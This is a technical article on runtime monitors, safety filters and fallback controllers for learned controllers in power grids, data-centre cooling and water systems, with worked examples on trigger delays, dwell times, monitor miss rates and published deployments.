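| Delay in steps | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 4.36 |
| 3 | 3.26 |
| 5 | 2.35 |
| 10 | 0.70 |
| 14 | None |

With a delay of 14 steps, the learned controller could push the system beyond recovery even from a deviation of zero. Waiting for three alarms in a row reduces false alarms, but it adds two steps of delay and lowers the trigger from 3.26 to 2.35. Computation and communication also take time. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), on telecom networks, requires the total time for making, checking and carrying out a decision to fit within the control loop's time limit.

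Real plants have many variables, and engineers rarely find the recoverable set by hand. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a barrier certificate, a function *h(x)* that is negative in every unsafe state and can't go from positive to negative while the fallback is in control. The fallback is therefore safe from any state where *h* is positive. At each step, the software estimates what *h* will be one control period later if the plant carries out the proposed action, then subtracts the largest possible error of that estimate. It switches to the fallback if the result is zero or less, or if the state might leave the range in which the error bound holds. The error bound makes the rule cautious, but in a simulated microgrid it switched only about three periods before a violation would have occurred.

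Designers can also train a neural network to serve as the barrier function. *Formal verification of neural certificates done dynamically* notes that such a function proves safety only after it has been verified, and proposes a monitor that checks it during operation over the region just ahead of the current state.

### Physical state or model uncertainty as the trigger

All the triggers so far use the physical state. A monitor can instead use the model's uncertainty, such as the spread of an ensemble or an out-of-distribution score. Triggers based on uncertainty fail in different situations from those based on the physical state.

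| Situation | Physical-state trigger | Uncertainty trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A software bug makes the controller push the wrong way on an ordinary day | Catches it | Usually misses it |
| All networks agree on a wrong action in an unfamiliar state | Catches it as the plant drifts | Misses it |
| The load forecast is far too low before a cold spell | Fires too late | May catch it |
| Conditions are new but harmless | Stays quiet | False alarm |

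The forecast example shows the main weakness of a trigger based on physical measurements, which is that it can fire too late. On Friday, when staff use the forecast to choose which power stations will run on Tuesday, every measurement can be normal. By the time the meters show a shortage, it may be too late to start the plants that could have prevented it. In that case, the system left the recoverable set days earlier, when staff made a choice that the meters don't measure.

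An uncertainty trigger is not directly linked to danger. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) distinguishes monitors that check behaviour against a clear safety specification from monitors that have only samples and must predict whether the current input is safe. A monitor that warned about every input would be safe, but the learned controller would never run.

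A monitor can also detect a failure too late for an intervention to help. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robot-control models and estimated the last moment at which an intervention could still have rescued each attempt. In one test setting, every monitor raised its alarm after that moment in more than half of the episodes where both times could be determined. The chance of rescue often ended early, so the late alarms don't necessarily mean the monitors were slow. One type of monitor, set to give false alarms in 5% of cases, gave them in 26.5%. The usual detection scores were also misleading, because all 262 failures were timeouts and a monitor could score well just by flagging long attempts. One measure's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 after a correction for length.

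Both kinds of trigger depend on assumptions made at design time, and those assumptions need their own monitor. If a new pump makes the deviation in the one-variable example grow by 12% a step instead of 10%, the fallback can recover only from deviations below 4.17, and the trigger should be set at 2.49. A monitor still set to 3.26 would switch too late, and the uncertainty score might not change. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose tracking the probability that each design assumption still holds and combining these probabilities into one measure of confidence in the safety guarantee. A conservation check on a tank or feeder could supply one of these probabilities.

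It seems better for an uncertainty alarm to restrict the learned controller and for a physical trigger to switch away from it. Switching when either fires is simpler, but then their false alarms add up. In the example, cutting the controller's largest outward push from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the highest safe trigger from 3.26 to 3.51. An uncertainty alarm would therefore reduce performance somewhat but leave more room for recovery. This division doesn't work for decisions like Friday's plant schedule, where the uncertainty alarm alone has to be enough to bring in the fallback.

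### Correcting single actions

A filter keeps the learned controller running and changes only its unsafe actions, by as little as possible. When the actions are discrete, such as opening a line, the filter is often called a shield. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a shield that simulates each proposed grid action one step ahead. If any line would exceed its thermal limit, the shield searches a short list of alternatives for a safe action that differs from the proposal in as few controls as possible.

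Looking one step ahead is enough only if the shield checks whether the fallback can recover from the next state. In the one-variable example, the shield has to compare the next state with 5. If it used the safe limit of 10 instead, it would allow a move to 9.9, from which the fallback cannot recover.

For continuous actions, such as a pump speed, designers often use a control barrier function. Like the barrier certificate, it is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at the edge. The filter lets it shrink by no more than a fixed share at each step. With *h = 5 − x* and a share of 20%, the rule is

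*5 − xₖ₊₁ ≥ 0.8(5 − xₖ)*, which means *uₖ ≤ 1 − 0.3xₖ*

If the learned controller always proposes an outward push of 0.2, the filter allows it at a deviation of 2 and cuts it to 0.1 at a deviation of 3. At 4.5, the filter replaces it with an inward push of 0.35, and at 5 with the full inward push of 0.5. The correction starts early and grows smoothly, so the plant avoids the abrupt change of a full switch. These figures assume that corrections take effect immediately, and a delay would require the same kind of margin as before.

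Filters suit a controller that is usually right. If the controller keeps pushing outward, the filter lets the deviation rise towards 5 and holds it there, where a small disturbance or an error in the plant model could push it past the limit. Switching fully to the fallback controller would bring the deviation back towards the target. Malik takes frequent interventions as a sign that the learned policy fits the constraints poorly, so a monitor can count the filter's corrections and switch fully when there are too many.

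Filtering can also prevent a controller that is still training from learning to avoid mistakes. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pendulum. In some training runs, the software replaced each unrecoverable action with a good one and trained on the replacement. In others, it penalised the unrecoverable action. All 1,000 tests of the controllers trained on replacements ended in an unrecoverable action, while the controllers trained with penalties produced none. Operators who retrain a filtered controller should therefore record the actions it proposed as well as what the plant did.

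### Returning control without oscillation

In the original Simplex design, the new controller stayed off after a switch until a person re-enabled it. If control returns automatically, the condition for returning has to be stricter than the condition for leaving, or the system will switch back and forth. This gap is called hysteresis. Phan and colleagues take control from the rover's network at 0.41 m from an obstacle when the rover is at top speed, and return it only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. In other tests, they simulate the learned controller for a number of steps and return control only if the simulation triggers no further switch. Damare and colleagues return control when the barrier function, at its current rate of change, would take at least a chosen number of steps to reach zero.

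Hysteresis can delay the next trip, but it does not fix a faulty controller. In the one-variable example, suppose the trigger is at 3.26 and the learned controller still pushes outward by 0.2 whenever it has control. If it regains control at 3.2, it trips again after one step, compared with three steps from 2 and six from 1. Limiting the number of returns would stop the cycle, for instance by locking out the learned controller after the third trip in an hour until an engineer has found the cause.

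Rapid switching can be dangerous even if both controllers are stable. For example, a made-up system has two deviations, *x* and *y*. At each step, the learned controller halves both but also adds *2y* to *x*. The fallback halves both but adds *2x* to *y*. Either controller, used alone, eventually brings both deviations to zero. The table starts from *x* = 1 and *y* = 1.

| Step | Learned controller alone (*x*, *y*) | Alternating every step (*x*, *y*) |
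|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5, 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.25, 0.25 | 1.25, 5.25 |
| 3 | 1.63, 0.13 | 11.1, 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.06, 0.06 | 5.6, 23.6 |

Each controller temporarily increases one deviation before it settles. Switching back and forth interrupts the settling, so the other controller takes over while the deviation it amplifies is still large. A minimum dwell time, the shortest time a controller must stay in charge, prevents this. In this example, the deviations die out if each controller stays in charge for at least five steps at a time.

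But a dwell time must not keep an unsafe controller in place. If the learned controller had to stay for five steps after each return, the monitor might have to wait that long to remove it. Applying the minimum only to the fallback is safer. In this example, a six-step minimum is then enough, even if the monitor removes the learned controller after one step.

Designers set dwell times according to the speed of the loop. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) estimates a loop delay of about 7 seconds for its telecom controller and uses a dwell time of 8 seconds, so that one decision takes effect before the next. Its test software will not start if the dwell time is shorter than the estimated delay. In Kaczmarek's *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications*, a space rover with a much faster loop stays in the safe state for at least 2 seconds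 or until it meets stability conditions.

### The risk that an imperfect monitor leaves

Suppose the learned controller makes ten unsafe proposals a year. The monitor misses 5% of them, and the fallback fails in 2% of the cases that the monitor catches. The expected number of hazardous events a year is

*10 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.69*

or about one every 17 months, compared with ten a year without protection. Missed detections account for 0.50 of the 0.69 and fallback failures for 0.19, so improving the monitor would help more than improving the fallback.

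The result is much worse if misses cluster in the conditions where the model fails. A 5% miss rate usually comes from tests under conditions that engineers thought to include. Suppose eight of the ten unsafe proposals come in unfamiliar conditions, where the monitor misses 40% of them because its networks give the same wrong answer. The total is then about 3.4 events a year. If the storm that creates those conditions also damages equipment the fallback needs, so that the fallback fails 10% of the time in them, the total is 3.8.

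Adding a second monitor helps less than it would if the two monitors' misses were independent. Two independent monitors that each miss 5% of unsafe proposals would both miss only 0.25%. *Reasoning about the Reliability* explains why independence is a poor assumption for systems with two protective channels. When one channel fails, the case is probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail too. For example, if each monitor misses 1% of the easy cases, which are 90% of the total, and 41% of the hard ones, each still misses 5% on average, but both miss 1.7%, about seven times the independent figure. With the original 2% failure rate for the fallback, two such monitors leave 0.37 hazardous events a year, compared with 0.69 for one monitor and 0.22 for two independent ones.

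Late detections also add to the risk. If a tenth of the monitor's detections come after the system has left the recoverable set, the effective miss rate rises from 5% to 14.5%, and the original 0.69 becomes 1.6. A 2026 article by Kaczmarek in *Neurocomputing* accounts for late detections, according to Al-Eryani's summary. It treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor, using its measured miss rate, false-alarm rate and spread of detection delays to derive an upper bound on the probability of failure over a limited period. The bound applies only if the measured rates hold in service.

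Guarantees on false alarms are easier to get than guarantees on misses. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) checks during operation whether a function of the system's state, called a certificate, falls on average, as it should if the system is behaving safely. The method keeps the probability of a false alarm below a chosen level across all its checks, but only experiments support its detection accuracy.

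*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) does give a bound on missed detections. In simplified form, it is

*miss probability ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV*

Here *δ* is the target miss rate and *n* is the number of calibration examples. *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how much the faults in service differ from those used for calibration, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a target of 5% and 99 examples, the bound is 6% if the faults are of the same kind. The bound rises to 36% if the distance is 0.3, which would allow up to 3.7 hazardous events a year in the example. An operator can calculate the first two terms in advance, but not the distance to faults that have never happened.

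## Choosing what to fall back to

The fallback in the one-variable example could always push the deviation back by 0.5 per step. A real fallback depends on sensors, staff, spare capacity or a current model of the plant, and the event that disables the learned controller may also disable some of these. Engineers therefore need a fallback that depends only on what is likely to remain available during such an event.

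### Why switching off is seldom safe

Some machines have a safe stopped state. A rover that has stopped can't run into anything, and a factory press is safe once the emergency stop has cut its power. Most infrastructure has no such state, because people depend on the service and the physical process continues when the controller stops. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a learned controller in commercial server rooms. The servers in one room drew about 555 kW, nearly all of which turns into heat. If the room held 1,000 cubic metres of air and the cooling stopped, that heat would warm the air by almost half a degree a second. Racks and walls would absorb much of the heat, but staff would probably still have only minutes to respond. A single chiller or pump can often stop safely if the others can carry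 its load.

### Six kinds of fallback

| Fallback | Information it needs | Speed | Main cost | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last setting | The last good command | Immediate | Small at first, then grows | Demand changes, or the command was wrong |
| Fixed schedule | A clock and a plan | Immediate | Waste on unusual days | The day differs too much from the plan |
| Classical feedback control | A few live measurements | Seconds to minutes | Wider safety margins | A sensor fails, the response lags, or equipment reaches its limit |
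| Optimisation on a physical model | Measurements, a forecast and a current model | Limited by how fast the equipment can move | Less efficient running, model upkeep | The model is out of date, or no solution exists |
| Manual operation | Displays, procedures and trained staff | Minutes or longer | Staff time | Decisions come too fast or too many at once |
| Controlled reduction of service | A list of what to cut and what to protect | Under a second with automatic switches | Some people lose service | The shortage exceeds what operators can cut |

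Holding the last setting suits a short loss of communication. Suppose a pump delivers 40 cubic metres an hour to a water tank with a surface area of 100 square metres, and customers use the same amount. If use rises to 60 while the pump holds its speed, the level drops 20 cm an hour, so a tank that starts 1 m above its lower limit reaches it after five hours. An unstable process allows much less time. In the one-variable example, a constant inward push of 0.3 balances a deviation of exactly 3. If a disturbance adds 0.1, that extra deviation grows by 10% a step, and within 32 steps the total passes 5, beyond which no fallback can recover the process. The software should hold the last command that passed its checks, since the latest one may have caused the switch to the fallback.

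Fixed schedules are common in traffic control. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes that cities and residents should be able to pause automated control, and specifies a fallback for each sector. For traffic, the fallback is a fixed-time plan with a walk phase in every cycle and priority for buses on chosen routes. In a simulated grid of 16 junctions, this plan took over from a controller designed to move as many vehicles as possible. The median pedestrian wait fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, while the average vehicle delay rose from 48.2 to 54.2 seconds. The pedestrian waits look too long for a plan that limits a pedestrian red to 60 seconds. People who arrive at random should wait less than 30 seconds on average, but the reported mean was 54.6 seconds. The results may include time before the fallback took over.

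A schedule fails when people don't follow it. In Mushkani's building simulation, a timetable turned the heating down at 20:00 although older visitors stayed until 22:00. The fallback keeps occupied rooms between 20 and 24 °C and carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million, so the building stayed warm until the visitors left. This removed two hours of discomfort and used 77 kWh more energy, or about 1%.

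Feedback control can enforce such limits with a few sensors. The standard type, PID (proportional–integral–derivative), calculates each command from the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Zhan and colleagues say that most data centres still use PID controllers that staff tune by hand and run conservatively. The main weakness of feedback control is that it reacts only after something has changed. Phaidra (2026), which sells AI cooling control and so has an interest in making PID look slow, puts the lag at three to five minutes in liquid-cooled computing clusters, where the load can jump within seconds. The lag is plausible because coolant takes time to warm up, and operators keep the coolant colder than necessary to allow for it.

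Optimisation on a physical model can be used to plan ahead. For power grids, Mushkani proposes N-1 dispatch without machine learning. N-1 dispatch sets power station outputs so that the grid stays within its limits after losing any one component. Suppose two parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, carry 150 MW from a cheap power station to a city. If one line failed, the other would be overloaded. A conservative redispatch cuts the transfer to 100 MW and gets the other 50 MW from a more expensive station near the city. If that station's power costs €40 more per megawatt-hour, the redispatch adds €2,000 an hour. The calculation may take seconds, but a station that can raise its output by 5 MW a minute needs ten minutes to deliver the extra 50 MW.

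Manual operation works best when there are few decisions to make. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that Google's data-centre staff at first carried out the AI's recommendations by hand, but said this took too much effort and supervision. A person can't match a controller that adjusts a dozen settings every five minutes, so anyone who takes over from it needs a simpler way to run the plant, even if it uses more energy.

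If there is no spare station near the city, operators have to cut demand. Mushkani's power fallback rotates the cuts among customers and exempts loads such as clinics and lifts. It also limits a disparity ratio, the fraction of protected customers' demand that is cut divided by the same fraction for everyone else. Protected customers are those with medical or accessibility needs. In a simulated day with 76.5 MWh of unavoidable cuts, the fallback lowered the ratio from 5.61 under the baseline to 0.69, and protected customers' share of the cuts from 65% to 19%. The baseline was designed to favour other customers, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence about real grids.

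Mushkani also offers a proof that a ratio kept below a cap at every step stays below it over the whole period. The proof fails if the two groups use power at different times. Suppose everyone loses 50% of their supply in one hour and 10% in the next, so the ratio is 1 in both. If protected customers need 90 MWh in the first hour and 10 MWh in the second, and the others need the reverse, protected customers lose 46% in total and the others 14%. The ratio over both hours is 3.3, far above Mushkani's suggested cap of 1.2. Operators who want a fair outcome over a day need to track the running total.

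### A ladder of degraded modes

Operators can combine several fallbacks in a ladder, so that they keep some of the learned controller's benefit when a problem is small. *Assured Autonomy*, a conceptual paper by Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), proposes three responses. If a measurement crosses a hard threshold, the software narrows the range of allowed actions. If the breaches persist, it switches to a conservative policy, and if the risk stays high, a person has to authorise each action. For the pump and tank, a ladder might look like this.

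| Mode | What sets the pump speed | What the mode needs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Learned controller, full range | All measurements and a demand forecast |
| Restricted | Learned controller, narrower range | All measurements and a demand forecast |
| Feedback | Level controller with a fixed target | The level sensor |
| Schedule | A fixed speed for each hour | A clock |
| Reduced service | Staff, with lower pressure or cuts to non-essential users | Working valves and a priority list |

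The automatic modes below the restricted mode need less and less information, so a failed sensor does not disable all of them. For example, if the level sensor breaks, the feedback mode cannot run, but the schedule still can.

The monitor must be able to skip modes, because trying each one takes time. With a three-step delay, the highest safe trigger in the one-variable example was 3.26. If the software first spends three more steps in a restricted mode that doesn't help, the trigger has to drop to 1.95.

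A temporary mode can also become permanent if nobody is responsible for ending it. Mushkani limits a pause to four hours if duty engineers order it, 72 hours if a city official does and 30 days if a civic board does. When a pause ends, someone should decide what to do with the learned controller rather than let it resume control automatically.

### Smooth transfer and enough authority

A fallback can disturb the plant when it takes over. Suppose a feedback controller for the tank calculates the pump speed as

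*u = 2e + I*

where *e* is the number of centimetres by which the level is below target. *I* is the accumulated term, which grows by 0.5*e* a minute. The learned controller runs the pump at 70% and keeps the level 3 cm below target for an hour. Meanwhile, the idle feedback controller keeps adding up the error. If *I* starts at zero, it reaches 90, so *u* is 96% and the pump jumps from 70% to 96% at the switch.

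The usual remedy, called bumpless transfer, is to keep resetting *I* so that the idle controller's output matches the command in force. Here *I* would be 70 − 6 = 64. The pump would stay at 70% at the switch and then speed up by 1.5 percentage points a minute. Gamble and Gao list smooth transfer among the eight safety mechanisms of Google's cooling controller, but do not describe how it works.

A fallback that takes over gradually can't correct deviations as large as one that acts at full strength immediately. In the one-variable example, a fallback that builds up to its full push of 0.5 over five steps can recover only from deviations up to 4.17, compared with 5 if it applies the full push from the start. A gradual transfer therefore suits planned or early switches, while a late switch needs the full push at once.

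The fallback also needs enough authority, meaning the physical capacity to undo what the learned controller did. Suppose the learned controller lets the tank run down to 0.5 m above its lower limit while waiting for cheap electricity at night. If customers use 60 cubic metres an hour and the pump can deliver at most 50, the tank reaches the limit after five hours, however well the fallback works. If demand can stay that high for eight hours, the learned controller must leave at least 0.8 m to keep the tank within the recoverable set.

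When a learned controller works well, operators can end up using the safety margin that the fallback needs. Phaidra says that its controller lets operators run warmer cooling water because it keeps temperature spikes small. Suppose a surge in computing load raises the temperature 8 °C above normal under PID, the fallback, but only 2 °C under the learned controller, so the operator runs the water 6 °C warmer. If the learned controller fails just before a surge, the temperature under PID will peak 6 °C higher than it would have with the original water temperature. The processors would then slow down to avoid damage, causing an unplanned reduction in service. Keeping some of the old margin uses more energy but lets PID handle the surge.

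Some of a controller's effects last long after the switch to a fallback. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, alternated daily between a learned controller and the existing rules at two cooling plants. They discarded the first two hours after every changeover because the previous controller's effects carried over. They also did not let the learned controller choose the order in which chillers start and stop, because staff could change that order only every few weeks and its effects were too slow for the model to handle. This also meant that the fallback would not inherit a decision it could not quickly reverse.

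### Fallbacks that decay or switch together

Equipment changes while a fallback is idle, so a physical model used as the fallback can become inaccurate. Luo and colleagues describe chillers that lose capacity over months or years as scale and dirt build up, then recover when someone cleans them. Temperature sensors drift, then jump when staff recalibrate them. Suppose a fallback controller uses a model in which two chillers can each remove 500 tons of heat (a ton is about 3.5 kW). For a load of 950 tons, the controller starts both. If dirt has cut their capacity by 10%, they fall 50 tons short. A physical model can also be expensive to build and maintain, which Luo and colleagues give as a reason for using a learned controller. A utility that chose learned control to avoid maintaining a model can't rely on that model as its fallback.

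Rule-based fallbacks need upkeep too. Before the tests, the team at Luo's sites tuned the existing rules, and Luo and colleagues infer that an average plant's rules perform worse. Even the tuned rules sometimes broke the limits, partly because people had set some limits too tightly. Engineers should therefore check even a long-established fallback against the same limits as the learned controller.

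Regular tests keep hidden faults from accumulating. If faults that nobody notices occur at a rate of *λ* a year and staff test the fallback every *T* years, the average chance that it fails when needed is roughly

*λT/2*

If a fallback develops one hidden fault every ten years on average, it has a 5% chance of failing when needed if it is tested annually, and a 0.4% chance if it is tested monthly. If it goes untested for ten years, the average chance over that period is about 37% (the formula is accurate only for short intervals). If a learned controller saves 9% to 13% of cooling energy, running on the old rules for one day a month to test them reduces that saving by only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. But a test on a mild day doesn't show whether the fallback can cope with a heatwave.

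Many sites may also switch to their fallbacks at the same time. Google's controller ran in the cloud and needed a constant connection to each data centre, so a network failure could return every connected site to its local rules. Suppose 100 sites each use 4.5 MW for cooling under learned control and 5 MW under the old rules. If each site spends 1% of the time on its fallback, independently of the others, more than five will be on fallback at once only about 0.05% of the time. If they all switch for the same reason, demand rises by 50 MW within minutes. Hotter weather than the controllers were trained on could cause this, and the grid would then have little spare capacity.

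Operators can stagger non-urgent switches to fallback by giving each site a random delay, and can do the same when control returns. Urgent switches can't wait, so the grid operator needs enough reserve to cover all the sites at once, as it does for the loss of a large power station. Units that fall back to local feedback can also disturb each other. Dai and colleagues describe the same problem in supply chains, where orders that make sense locally can combine with delays to produce large swings.

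### Data-centre cooling since 2018

Data-centre cooling has one of the longest public records of learned control with a fallback. Google reported in 2016 that AI recommendations had cut cooling energy by up to 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted this figure for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. By 2018, according to Gamble and Gao, Google's AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The software discarded actions it had low confidence in and checked the rest against the operators' safety constraints. A local control system then checked the chosen action again.

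If the AI still broke a constraint, the plant automatically switched to a neutral state. Staff could also leave AI control at any time and return to the site's rules. Google kept the AI within a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings.

Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, describe a similar algorithm in more detail. An ensemble predicts an average *μ* and a spread *σ* for each constrained quantity, and the software rejects an action if

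*μ + ασ > limit*

where *α* sets the degree of caution. Suppose the limit on water temperature is 7.0 °C and *α* is 2. An action with a prediction of 6.5 and a spread of 0.4 fails, because the sum is 7.3, while one with a prediction of 6.8 and a spread of 0.05 passes. If no safe action remains, the existing rules take over, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

Others have since put learned cooling controllers into service. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a model that sets the airflow. It was trained in a physics-based simulator so that its training could include conditions missing from past data. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) test proposed policies in a continuously updated simulation of the plant, and experts check the policies before use.

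| Source | Extent | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and Gao | Several Google data centres | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling, after 12% at launch | Past performance |
| Luo and colleagues | Two commercial sites, three months each | 9% and 13% less energy | Tuned rules on alternate days |
| Meta | One region from 2021, wider rollout under way in 2024 | 20% less fan energy, 4% less water | Original airflow settings |
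| Zhan and colleagues | Two server rooms, over 2,000 hours in 2024 | 14% to 21% less air-cooling energy relative to server energy | PID control at similar loads |
| Zhang and colleagues | One real cooling system | Up to 4.09% less energy | Conventional control |
| Phaidra | Live computing clusters, with a fleet-wide rollout at the cloud company CoreWeave | 75% to 80% smaller temperature overshoots | Tuned PID control |

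These results are hard to compare, as Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns about reported savings in general. Zhan's controller slowed the fans and opened the cold-water valves further, but the measure counts only the air-cooling units and leaves out any extra work for the chillers. The alternating days at Luo's sites give a fairer comparison than Google's past performance, which weather or new equipment could have affected. Luo and colleagues also found smaller savings in hot weather and at high loads, when the equipment was near its maximum. An operator who switches to the old rules early on a hot day would therefore give up relatively small savings.

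There is much less evidence on the fallbacks themselves. Neither Gamble and Gao nor Meta report how often a fallback took over or what happened next, and Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours of data after each changeover that would show how smooth it was. Zhan and colleagues report no safety violations, but their data centre's operator also limited the risk by letting the learned controller run only 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room at first, then 6, and finally all of them. In the early stages, the remaining units could have made up for some mistakes, but that protection ended once the learned controller ran the whole room.

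## Tests of switching and filtering on simulated power grids

Operators of real plants avoid the conditions that trigger a fallback, but researchers can create them on a simulated grid and compare controllers with and without protection. Three single-author papers from 2026 test learned grid controllers this way. One design switches to its fallback when an uncertainty score is high, and the other two simulate each proposed action before carrying it out.

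### A fallback triggered by disagreement

In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, Zhang (2026) trained a controller for a distribution network, the local part of a grid that delivers power to customers. Every hour, the controller sets the output of small generators, the charging of batteries and the positions of equipment that regulates voltage. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, in a simulator. The reward is the negative of the operating cost, and a separate penalty applies to overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits.

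One network, the actor, proposes the action. Other networks, the critics, predict the total future reward after penalties. Each critic outputs a distribution of possible totals, because demand and sunshine vary. Zhang trains several critics and runs each one several times with dropout switched on, which gives *B* predicted distributions, *P₁* to *P_B*. The epistemic score is their mean squared distance from their average, *P̄*:

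*E = (1/B) Σ W²(P_b, P̄)*

*W* is the Wasserstein distance. For a single quantity such as total reward, *W²* is the mean squared difference between matching quantiles, so it compares the low outcomes of one distribution with the low outcomes of the other, and the high outcomes with the high. Each quantile of the average distribution is the average of the critics' values for that quantile.

Suppose one critic predicts −20, −17 and −14 for the low, middle and high outcomes, and another predicts −26, −17 and −8. Their averages are −23, −17 and −11. Each critic's squared differences from these averages are 9, 0 and 9, and the score is the mean of these, 6. Both critics predict the same mean outcome, −17, so a score based only on means would show no disagreement.

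The score also depends on choices made in training. Zhang adds a term that pushes the critics' mean predictions apart so they don't all converge on the same answer, and the developer sets the term's weight. Raw scores from separately trained ensembles are not comparable, so Zhang calibrates the threshold for each ensemble. A utility that retrained the controller would have to recalibrate the threshold.

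To set the switching threshold, Zhang compares the learned controller with a reference policy on data held back from training. A state is critical if the learned controller then earns much less reward than the reference or incurs much more constraint cost. The threshold is the *ε*-quantile of the scores in these critical states, where *ε* is the tolerated share of misses. With 200 critical states and a tolerance of 10%, the threshold is near the 20th lowest score, so the fallback takes over in about 180 of them. Unlike a threshold set on ordinary hours, this one fixes the miss rate on the calibration states and doesn't limit false alarms.

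The fallback is an optimal power flow, a calculation that finds the cheapest settings for the current hour within the network's limits. It uses a physical model of the network, with the equations simplified so that they can be solved reliably.

### Spotting unfamiliar days and predicting harm

Zhang's main test uses a model of a European low-voltage feeder with 907 buses, or connection points. The simulated feeder has 102 controllable generators, 51 solar units and 13 batteries. Each episode covers one day in 24 hourly steps. The unfamiliar days include demand surges, sudden losses of solar output, noisy readings and demand curves from London smart meters.

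Zhang compares the critics' disagreement with four simple detectors that measure how unusual the actor's internal features are. The last two columns give Spearman rank correlations, which are 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 | Correlation with lost reward | Correlation with extra constraint cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
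| Critics' disagreement | 0.986 | 5.80% | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Kernel density | 0.977 | 5.94% | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.976 | 5.95% | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.973 | 6.41% | −0.22 | 0.04 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 | 8.42% | −0.16 | 0.08 |

The critics have hardly any advantage in detection. The 0.986 score is for the largest ensemble, with 11 critics. Seven critics scored 0.971, slightly below the kernel density detector, which needs no ensemble. The simple detector would be enough for an operator who only wanted an alarm for unusual days.

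The methods differed in how well they ranked unfamiliar days by damage. The critics' disagreement tended to be higher on days when the learned controller lost more reward. The simple detectors' scores had slightly negative correlations with lost reward, but these varied so much between trained models that they are hard to distinguish from zero. Methods can detect unfamiliar days equally well and still rank them differently, because the order among those days does not affect AUROC. A distance detector may give a high score to a day of very low demand that is easy to manage, while a slightly higher evening peak can overload a line. The critics predict costs and violations, so their disagreement at least reflects uncertainty about the damage.

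Work on image classifiers had already measured these two abilities separately. *DEUP* (2021) reports the rank correlation between uncertainty and true error alongside the detection AUROC, and *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) scores detection and selective prediction as different tasks. For a switching rule, the correlation with harm matters more than detection, because an operator with a limited amount of fallback wants to use it on the worst days.

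However, the correlation of 0.61 may overstate how good the score is. All costs are larger on a day with high demand, so the critics' predictions probably differ by more, and a poor decision loses more reward. Part of the correlation could therefore reflect how large the day's costs are. Ranking the same days by total demand, or by the critics' average prediction, would test this, but Zhang compares the score only with detectors that have no information about cost.

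### How much fallback it takes

Zhang then used the score to trigger the fallback. The table adds a comparison with choosing the same number of episodes at random. On average, random choice would remove a share of the extra cost no larger than the share of episodes chosen.

| Tolerated misses | Episodes with fallback | Extra constraint cost removed | Removed by random choice, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
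| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% | 75.8% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% | 61.5% |

At the stricter setting, 6% of the extra constraint cost in critical states remained, compared with at least 24% under random choice, so the score directs the fallback to the worse days. But even the looser setting takes the learned controller out of service for at least part of the day in more than 60% of episodes. Tightening the setting from 20% to 10% adds fallback in another 14% of episodes and removes another 6% of the extra cost.

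Everyday use might require fallback less often, but Zhang does not give the share of ordinary days among the test episodes or a separate fallback rate for them. A utility would need that rate first, because it determines how often the learned controller would run.

The violations were often small. Without fallback, the median constraint cost on unfamiliar days was 1,887. Under Zhang's default weights, a line running one percentage point over its rating for an hour adds 1,000 to this cost, so the median is equivalent to a single line running at about 102% of its rating for an hour. Some days were much worse, and Zhang shows that sending the highest-scoring days to the fallback also lowers the 95th percentile of the cost.

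The 10% tolerance holds only for bad states like those in the calibration set, which all came from synthetic changes to demand, solar output and prices. If the real bad states differ from these by a total variation distance of 0.3, the miss rate could reach about 40%, by the same reasoning as the bound on missed detections in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. Small shifts are a particular concern because, in an earlier test on a 20-kilovolt network, Zhang's score rose strongly with noisy readings and real demand data, but only mildly when a generative model produced days close to the training data.

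Zhang used the real London readings only for how demand varied over the day, rescaled the daily total to the usual range, and kept each connection point's share of demand fixed. The test therefore includes no London days with unusually high total demand and no shifts in demand between connection points.

### What the learned controller adds

Zhang also ran model predictive control, an optimisation that plans ahead with a physical model, as an offline reference. It earned an average reward of −16.53 and never broke a limit. With the best of three penalty weightings, the learned controller earned −17.58, about 6% worse, and broke limits slightly. It beat six other learning methods on both reward and constraint violations, but a utility that already has a usable network model would compare it with model predictive control.

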